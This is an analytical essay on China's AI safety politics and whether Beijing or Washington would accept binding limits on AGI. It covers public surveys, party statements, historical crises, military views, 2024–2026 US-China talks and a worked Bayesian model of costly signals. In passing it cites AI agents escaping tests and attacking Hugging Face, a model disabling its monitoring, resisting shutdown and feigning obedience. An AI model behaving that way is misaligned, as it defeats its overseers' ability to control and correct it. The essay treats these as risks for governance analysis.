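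About 85 percent of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent doubted that it would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Their biggest worry was surveillance. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. Americans who answered a nearly identical question also put AI last, so the ranking is weak evidence that Chinese people are unusually complacent.

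The survey has serious limits. The researchers recruited volunteers through campus message boards and paid them a small sum, and elite students don't represent the country as a whole. The students also answered before AI agents had begun breaking out of tests. And many people in China might say yes to any question about whether the government should regulate something.

Surveys of the wider public show a similar mix of optimism and support for rules. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. When the Center for Long-Term AI, a Chinese research group, asked about the pause letter, 27 percent of its Chinese respondents supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91 percent wanted a mandatory safety and ethics framework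 for models used in social services. Chinese leaders would probably meet little public resistance if they tightened the rules, but the public is not pressing them to stop AI development.

### A safety institute without staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Singer and his co-authors trace it to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes and China signed a declaration on catastrophic risk. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists liked the idea of a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organisations and websites, hoping to become the official institute.

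The government chose none of them. The association that appeared just before the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is a coalition of eight institutions, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and two bodies under the industry ministry. Other countries' safety institutes had formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains the association partly as a way for China to take part. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

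The association can speak for China, bring experts together and lend its members prestige, but it cannot order a company to test a model or stop a release. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 employees. An official of the NDRC, China's planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the association, but Singer and colleagues suspect the government does so mainly to gain a part in global talks.

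Its recent work fits that suspicion. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, the association held a closed meeting for more than 70 people, including foreign diplomats, on how to test frontier models and get countries to recognise each other's safety standards. Such work could become important if governments ever agreed on limits. The association has achieved less within China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The association reissued a slightly broader version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign that version. A few Chinese companies also joined the international commitments developers made in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers found that none of them had kept those promises, though compliance was patchy among companies elsewhere too.

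### Does anyone at the top listen?

Chinese leaders have adopted some of the experts' concerns. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. At its April 2025 study session, the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the people behind the association may be influencing the leadership.

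The dates make it hard to credit the association itself. The Central Committee acted seven months before the association launched. In January 2025, also before the launch, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The professor who lectured the Politburo in April, Zheng Nanning, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of the association's founding institutions. Yao and Xue may well have influenced officials through their older connections, but nobody outside the leadership can show which advice persuaded them.

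China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* infers from this that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The listing is weak evidence for that, since an "AI security incident" could also be a large data leak. But it does give officials a reason to plan and rehearse a response, and local governments in China are more likely to prepare for dangers named in the national plan.

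In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and it made this warning alongside others about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries.

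The Party press had taken nearly the opposite line five months earlier. In *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei called AI a tool without consciousness, warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to "strategic misjudgment", and said China should seize its opportunity. Two such different articles in one year suggest that the Party has no settled view of how dangerous AI is, which gives Yao and Zeng some room to argue.

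### Why the Party might be cautious

The best reason to expect caution is that the Communist Party dislikes anything powerful that it does not control. It has brought the army, the courts, the largest companies and the main religions under its supervision, and an AI that ignored orders would threaten its control more than any of them could. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

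But the same instinct could make the Party want AGI more. In November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence service, complained that institutions were lagging behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that his remedies included faster legislation, stronger central leadership by the Party and a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time. He told officials to prepare for the worst, but his proposals would also make the state more dependent on AI. A leader who fears disorder could easily trust a system that seems obedient and could help find troublemakers, even though a deceptive AI would also seem obedient.

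The Party can also act on its fears faster than most governments, because it can close a company without first winning a lawsuit or a vote. Its response to unemployment shows that it will sometimes accept slower adoption of AI for the sake of stability. In October 2026 the State Council asked for a "steady and cautious" approach in industries that employ many people, and for a job-risk assessment before officials approve projects likely to cause major employment shocks. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, doubts that the policy will work well, because Chinese data are unreliable and companies often find ways around rules that protect jobs. Still, officials asked for caution about a harm that had barely begun. But they understand unemployment and know which workers might protest over it, while there is no comparable group to protest over the risk of losing control of AI.

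### Why worry might stop halfway

Local officials have strong reasons to ignore safety problems at local AI companies, because the central government judges them partly on growth. Cities compete for these companies with money, land and cheap computing power. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Beijing to Z.ai and Moonshot. An official who reported that a local company's model had tried to disable its monitoring could lose the city a valuable company, while everyone else would benefit from the warning. Mayors in other countries also court employers, but they usually have less power over what local journalists write.

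In a system like China's, bad news often reaches senior officials late or not at all, because subordinates who report a problem may be blamed for it and are tempted to fix it quietly or wait. Elsewhere, a worried engineer whose boss won't act can try a journalist, a court or an outside auditor. In China the Party supervises the press and the courts, and the leading AI auditors belong to the state or need its goodwill, so an engineer's best hope is to reach a senior official who wants to hear about the problem.

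Regulators also depend on politics. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the CAC and the science ministry enforce AI rules in campaigns, strictly when the leadership is interested and unevenly at other times. The essay argues that this need not make regulation fail if the regulators are competent and others can see what they do. Campaigns suit problems such as fake videos, which inspectors can clean up in three months, but they are a poor way to supervise a laboratory, because its most dangerous period may fall between campaigns.

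### Five tests from China's record

Five days after a tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, China's State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of every nuclear site in the country. No Chinese reactor had failed, and China was building more reactors than any other country. Approvals resumed in October 2012, with stricter standards and only for sites on the coast. This is the best evidence that Beijing can learn from another country's disaster. But the government already licensed every reactor, a few state companies built them all, and a 19-month delay could not have let a rival dominate China. China has no licence for training AI that it could suspend, and Beijing announced no halt after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

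On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, which then wrongly showed a clear track. One high-speed train ran into another, killing 40 people. Official investigators found that the equipment had serious design flaws and that the railways ministry had let it into service without proper review. The ministry both ran the trains and oversaw their safety, and it was expanding the network rapidly. Workers buried parts of the wreckage and censors tried to limit reporting, but angry posts spread online. Within three weeks the government had lowered train speeds and suspended approvals of new lines, and in 2013 it abolished the ministry. No Chinese high-speed crash since has been nearly as deadly. An AI laboratory that rushed a model past its own reviewers could fail in the same way, but if the model were an AGI and escaped, the laboratory might not get the chance to learn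 from the accident as the railway did.

In November 2018 an American magazine revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos, and he announced that twin girls had been born. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade this but carried no serious penalty. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet. The authorities halted his work within days, a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and from March 2021 the criminal law banned implanting edited embryos. The state acted quickly once the experiment was public, but it had failed to detect a breach of its own rules. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a few embryos because it needs an enormous data centre, but the model's capabilities are much easier to hide, especially while only its developer has access to it.

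**The first weeks of COVID-19.** Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of strange pneumonia cases in late December 2019. On 3 January police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an electronic system for reporting outbreaks directly to Beijing, but local officials interfered with hospitals' reports. National health officials privately called the situation grave on 14 January, but the public learned only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later the government sealed off the city of 11 million. Other governments, including that of the US, then wasted much of the warning they had. Of the five cases, this one applies best to AGI, because the first signs of trouble would probably be ambiguous, technical and embarrassing to the people who saw them. An AI that could copy itself might spread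 widely in much less than the three weeks it took to warn the public.

**The crackdown on internet platforms.** In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators ten days earlier. Over the next year the state fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and largely abolished for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Officials had known for years about Ant's risky lending and Alibaba's pressure on merchants, so new information does not explain the timing. The campaign eased in 2022 as the economy weakened, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting of favoured entrepreneurs. The case applies directly to AI in one respect, because Alibaba and Tencent now build leading models and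 know what Beijing can do to them. The easing also suggests that a pause on AI would be hard to sustain through a slump.

In each case Beijing moved within days or weeks once its leaders saw the problem as urgent. The delays came earlier, when the only people who knew of the danger lacked the power to stop it or did not want to report it. There was no such delay after Fukushima because people around the world saw the plant explode on television. China would therefore probably react hard to a visible AI accident, perhaps harder than the United States would. It is much less likely to act on a worrying log file seen only inside a Hangzhou laboratory. However, these cases are famous, and officials may have quietly prevented other accidents.

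### The military

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) worry both that AI will fail in battle and that China will have too little of it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts complain of poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders cannot trust or understand. In July 2025, writers in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill people indiscriminately and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

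Most of this concerns reliability. An officer wants a drone that hits the right target and keeps working when the enemy jams its signals. That gives the PLA a selfish reason to test its systems well, which helps prevent some accidents. But an AI that performed perfectly in every exercise while hiding its aims would satisfy most of these critics.

The fear of falling behind is at least as old. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania quoted Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, as saying that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. Her title comes from an idea in PLA writing that combat will become too fast for people to follow. An army that believes this has a reason to take people out of decisions even if it would prefer to keep them in, because waiting for human approval could mean losing to a faster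 enemy.

Recent wars have increased the fear. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi* in April 2026 that the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare, according to Trivium China (2026). He listed its use in intelligence, targeting and combat operations. Chinese diplomats talk more about restraint. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, asked governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported, but neither he nor Chen speaks for the army.

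The Party's insistence on commanding the army should favour human control, since a weapon that chooses its own targets takes a decision away from the Party as well as from the officer. But Chinese leaders also doubt their officers. The PLA's own press has complained for years of commanders who cannot judge a situation or make a decision, and Xi has purged many senior officers since 2023. A leader with those worries would be attracted to software that gives sound advice and has no political ambitions. The purges also make it riskier for an officer to report that an expensive new system does not work.

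Outsiders can see little of how the PLA settles these arguments. The Pentagon published a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, so critics can compare American conduct with a written rule. The PLA has published nothing comparable. Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover drones, cyberattacks and targeting systems, where the pressure to act at machine speed is greatest.

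## How can outsiders tell whether Beijing would accept limits?

Since 2023 Beijing has signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risk, joined Washington in a statement on nuclear weapons, and agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps required it to slow down a Chinese company. They show that Beijing will discuss the danger, but they are weak evidence about whether it would accept a limit that stopped both Chinese and American companies from training or using certain models. Washington's promises in the same talks have required just as little of it.

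### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty for breaking it. People can still believe cheap talk when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can trust each other's hand signals, because neither wants a crash. Cheap talk is much less believable when the speaker gains from being trusted whatever its plans are. A government that intended to race ahead would want its rival to think it was cautious, since the rival might then relax.

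A costly signal is an act that hurts an insincere party more than a sincere one, and enough that the insincere party would not imitate it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from eastern Europe. A leader who planned to attack the West would have needed those tanks, while one who only wanted to defend his country could spare many of them.

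The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of sending such a signal. A government can sink costs, which means giving something up immediately, for example by cancelling a training run. Or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word. Public promises tie the hands of leaders whose voters or newspapers punish them for breaking them. They tie Xi's hands less, because the Party supervises the press. They may not tie Trump's much either, since he often contradicts himself and seems to suffer little for it.

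### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would accept real limits. Xi then gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. The observer guesses that a sincere government would give this speech with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.7, because it makes China look responsible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the new probability that Beijing is sincere:

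(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56 percent

Now suppose that Beijing instead does something expensive, such as holding back a leading model because it resisted shutdown. A sincere government might do this with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 86 percent

These numbers are invented, but the method also shows what to make of silence and inaction.

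| What the observer sees | Chance if Beijing is sincere | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| No speech | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No costly act | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The act is much better evidence of sincerity than the speech, even though a sincere government is more likely to give the speech than to perform the act. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to do something than an insincere one, and that ratio is 6 to 1 for the act but only 9 to 7 for the speech. The absence of such speeches would be more informative than their presence, so outsiders should take notice if Chinese leaders stopped talking about human control.

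After an observer has heard one of Xi's speeches, the rest add little evidence, because the same officials draft them for the same reasons. If the speeches were independent, seven of them would raise the observer's belief to about 85 percent, almost as high as the single act would.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 10 percent would move only to 13 percent after the speech and to 40 percent after the act. Two reasonable people could therefore see Beijing make a real sacrifice and still disagree about whether to trust it.

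### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the resulting declaration, as did the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration restricted nobody, so China gave up almost nothing by signing. On the second day, a smaller group of like-minded governments and leading companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing new models. Sceptics can fairly say that China signed only the part that required no work. But the smaller group was meant for America's friends, so China could not have shown good faith by joining it.

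Xi met President Biden two weeks later in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive at first, then gradually realised there was little downside to having AI on the agenda. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing's agreement to talk was weak evidence that it would accept limits, because a government with no interest in limits would also agree to talks with little downside.

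The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A large American delegation wanted to discuss AI escaping human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed this concern as academic and soon turned the conversation to American export controls. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios that Beijing used the Biden-era talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She said Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical knowledge of AI.

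Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Geneva exchange as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". That is standard diplomatic language, and the American account is more specific. But what the Americans saw has other explanations. The foreign ministry represents China in talks on AI, so its presence was partly routine. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials regarded any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also thought loss of control seemed abstract to them because they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming.

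What could change Beijing's position depends on which explanation is right. If Chinese officials did not believe in the danger, evidence could change their minds, and OpenAI's agents have since provided some. If they believed in it but feared a trap, Washington would have to offer better terms. If Beijing only wanted to learn what the Americans knew, more evidence and better terms would achieve little. The Geneva talks fit all three explanations, and they clearly show only that Beijing was not ready to discuss limits in May 2024.

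At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a larger promise. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could still analyse warning data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal", and Beijing did agree to something specific. But neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and the Communist Party has obvious reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The agreement also included no way to check compliance. It suggests that Beijing will accept a limit that matches its own interests, but a limit on AGI would be much harder to accept.

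The official dialogue then stalled, this time because of Washington rather than Beijing. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it, but they did not seem particularly interested. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. The lack of talks in 2025 was therefore not a sign of Chinese indifference.

### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the Trump administration's mind about the talks. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in both countries, and Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May gave them an occasion to resume. Just before the summit, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Americans seemed to be the ones pushing for the discussion, though he had no inside information.

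The two leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said the aim was a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University notes that this moved the conversation away from what the two states might do to each other. Beijing gave up little by agreeing to it in principle, since almost every government wants to keep better weapons from terrorists.

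Terrorists can download open weights like anyone else, so keeping dangerous models from them could require China to give up much of the foreign influence that open models bring. The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls may offer some evidence of whether Beijing would do this. If the final rules stop Chinese companies from publishing models that help attackers, Beijing will have given up some of that influence. The evidence would still be mixed, because the same rules could protect trade secrets.

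Chips are a more confusing test. Around the time of the summit, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. It attributes China's caution to the American conditions, under which Washington would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials fear that someone could tamper with them there.

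Turning down good chips is a sacrifice for a country as short of computing power as China. But it is not evidence that Beijing would accept limits, because a government determined to win the race might also refuse the chips to build up its own suppliers. American export controls are a weak signal of caution for a similar reason. They reduce Nvidia's sales, but they slow down Chinese laboratories without slowing American ones.

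Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, suspects that Beijing exaggerates its lack of interest in AGI. He told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" and that China was not trailing the United States by strategic choice. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing seeks better terms by pleading that it is behind, citing China's entry to the World Trade Organization. This is a reason to examine the terms of any agreement closely, but less of a reason to expect no agreement, since a country that bargains hard may still accept the result.

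Beijing may also not have decided yet whether to accept limits. When Sheehan asked people involved in China's 2025 safety framework what its new language on loss of control meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not know what they thought about it. The worked example assumes Beijing is already either sincere or insincere and outsiders only have to find out which. If officials are undecided, what Washington offers could affect their decision.

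### Washington, September 2026

The first round of the new dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Vice-Premier He has far more authority than the diplomats who usually represent China on AI, so his role suggests that Beijing was taking the subject more seriously. But neither he nor Bessent is an AI expert, and holding the talks alongside tariff negotiations makes it easier for both sides to trade AI safety for something else.

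When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. Sing Tao Daily reported that, before the summit, Bessent had said the planned hotline should help the two countries reach a common understanding of major risks, including runaway agents. That was a change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation had treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem.

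An AI hotline could be very useful, but agreeing to one shows little about whether either side would accept limits. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack, and Washington would need a fast way to explain. Even a government racing to build AGI would want a hotline to help avoid an accidental war. Moscow and Washington set up theirs in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

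The channel would be better evidence if the two governments had agreed on when to use it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wanted to know whether the text defined an "incident" and who would handle calls on each side. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a market crash would need different experts. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. China is somewhat closer to the first step, because its companies already have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Neither government is known to have told the other about an embarrassing incident of its own, which would be its first real sacrifice for the channel.

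Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could produce. He pointed out that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief would also make an American offer to freeze both sides where they stand unattractive to Beijing.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US government had issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by Global Times (2026). He had said similar things about human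 control in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September. By the logic of the worked example, this third statement should change outsiders' views very little.

The main new promise was the unwritten one on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. He described a rule against launching any "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond Lima, because it could cover drones, cyberattacks and conventional war. But "major" could exclude many of the fast, small decisions that armies most want to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The person involved would then mainly approve what the machine had suggested.

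China protested against the chip rule and warned of countermeasures, but did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November its Commerce Ministry extended a pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. This is modest evidence that Beijing will keep a bargain under provocation when it values the bargain enough. But Washington says that China has not kept its promise under the same truce to ease supplies of rare earths, according to Sky News Arabia.

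The two sides scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Exchanging testing methods with the United States would help Chinese laboratories catch up on tests for frontier risks. It carries some danger for the side that shares more, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it, though Sheehan believes the two countries could safely share fairly general information. Because Beijing would benefit from receiving American methods, its willingness to receive them would not show that it would accept limits. Outsiders would learn much more if China published or handed over the results of tests on Chinese models, including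 unfavorable results.

### Why Chinese media call a slowdown a ploy

After Amodei and other American executives called in September for slower AI development, *China Daily* described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. Sceptics conclude from these reactions that Beijing would reject any limit on development. They can add that China has since given no sign of wanting to slow down, and that its own standards committee calls innovation the first priority.

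The accusation was plausible, given Amodei's condition that China must not catch up. In May, during the Beijing summit, Anthropic had also warned in a published report that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in the export controls to narrow the American lead. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the company wanted a slower race in which America stayed ahead. Amodei could sincerely fear losing control and also want China to lose.

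A Chinese government willing to accept equal limits would probably have rejected this proposal too. Suppose a willing government would reject it 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 95 percent. An observer who saw a 50 percent chance that Beijing was willing should lower that estimate only to about 46 percent after the rejection. China's response would be much stronger evidence of unwillingness if Washington had offered terms that bound both countries equally and Beijing had still called them a trick.

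Some of the Chinese objections were about who would be in charge. *China Daily* compared the American plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and argued that a global safety framework without China would not be global, according to CNA. *Global Times* said that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. These complaints could be excuses, but Washington could test whether they are by inviting China to help write the rules.

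State media are also an imperfect guide to what Chinese officials would accept in private. So are scholars at state think tanks, such as Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who put forward a proposal in September 2026. Beijing can use a scholar's proposal to test an idea, then adopt it if Washington likes it and disown it if not. Such a proposal doesn't commit Beijing to anything until an official repeats it in talks.

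American export controls give Beijing another reason for distrust. American officials say the controls are not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to contain their country. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is asking for trust while trying to deprive China of the chips it would need if that trust proved misplaced. But a government that wanted no limits could also use this grievance, by demanding more chips at every meeting and blaming Washington when the talks failed. Outsiders can't tell whether Beijing is distrustful or avoiding limits until Washington offers a concession on chips in return for a specific restriction.

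### The same test for Washington

A Chinese analyst would find it at least as hard to tell whether Washington would accept limits. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything else that would control or stifle it. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

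Trump gave up little by making his speech, but it was more informative than Xi's. Promising to control AI makes almost any leader look good, so leaders do it whether or not they would accept international limits. A leader who would accept limits has less reason to reject them in front of the people he might negotiate with. Suppose a president willing to accept limits would give Trump's speech with probability 0.2, and an unwilling one with probability 0.5. A Chinese analyst who had put the chance that Trump was willing at 50 percent should then lower it to about 29 percent.

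There are reasons not to lower it that far. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News the same day that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may also object less to a deal with Xi, in which he would have a larger part, than to rules from a global body. But in September he had told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". If he believes that, he has a strong reason to refuse any limit that might lose him the lead, even one agreed with Xi.

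Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead, according to The Straits Times. This fits with Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, since a binding limit might threaten that lead and talks do not. If Chan is right, Washington could lose interest in the talks as Chinese models improve, which is when limits on both sides would matter more.

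American conduct doesn't show whether Washington would accept limits either. Federal testing of frontier models is still voluntary. OpenAI made a sacrifice when it paused some of its training after its agents escaped, but a company's decision doesn't show what its government would accept. Both governments also want the offensive abilities they warn about. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*.

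If the Geneva delegation counts against Beijing, the lost year of 2025 should also count against Washington. Both governments have now agreed to a hotline and put trade negotiators in charge of it, but its details remain unsettled. Neither government has offered to stop anything its own companies want to do.

### Acts that would be informative

The easiest improvement would be for Beijing to send technical experts to the talks. Hart says Washington will know the talks are real when such experts appear on the Chinese side. Shanghai AI Lab and the bodies that write China's safety frameworks already have suitable people. But sending them would be easy, and an insincere government could do it to gather better information, so their presence would be only slightly more convincing than a speech. It would be more convincing if they had authority to discuss results from Chinese models.

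A better sign would be for Beijing to use the incident channel against its own interest. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers and nobody outside China had noticed. Telling Washington would embarrass the company, expose a weakness and invite demands for compensation. A government that took part in the talks only for show would almost certainly keep quiet. Washington could send an equally strong signal by reporting a similar incident involving an American company's agent before China discovered it.

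China could also act without waiting for an agreement. It could legally require its laboratories to test in-house models for deception and resistance to shutdown, which would slow them down. The strongest domestic evidence that Beijing would accept limits would be an order to delay a leading model because it had failed such a test, especially if an American competitor gained from the delay. The chatbot delays of 2023 show that Beijing can accept commercial losses for the sake of control, but at that time it mostly wanted to control political speech.

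Negotiators should not assume that a country is making a sacrifice whenever it accepts a limit. The United States would give up little by agreeing to a freeze at today's level, because it would keep its lead. If the ceiling were set just above today's best American models, China would give up little at first, since its companies could keep improving until they reached it. Beijing also says it does not seek an all-powerful superintelligence. If that is true, it should be willing to renounce one on equal terms, so outsiders would learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance.

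Outsiders would learn most from a limit that immediately hurt the side accepting it. Beijing might agree to keep the weights of its most dangerous models private, or let foreign experts check what a large computing cluster was doing. For Washington, it would mean offering a rule that stopped an American training run before it stopped a Chinese one.

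## Why might a state that prefers safety still build AGI unsafely?

Even if both governments sincerely preferred safe AGI later to dangerous AGI sooner, they could still end up racing, because the best choice for each depends on what the other does.

No authority stands above Washington and Beijing to enforce an agreement between them. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a government that held back its laboratories under an agreement would have nobody to appeal to if the other side cheated. It might also never catch up. A country that falls behind in fighter jets can build better ones ten years later, but losing the race to AGI might leave it facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage that could last.

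Safety work also takes time. A laboratory that spends six months finding out whether its model deceives evaluators finishes six months later, and it can't use the computing power for those tests to train its next model. Neither government can be sure that the other is holding back, because from the outside a data centre running safety experiments looks the same as one training a more powerful model.

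A cautious government can't guarantee a safe world by waiting. If its rival doesn't wait too, the world gets a risky AGI anyway, and the rival owns it. The cautious government's leaders may decide they would rather take the risk themselves. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, and then both countries hurry, even though neither wanted to and both understood the danger.

### The security dilemma

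This reasoning predates modern AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described how even states that only want to keep what they have can end up threatening each other. Many of the steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the large navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

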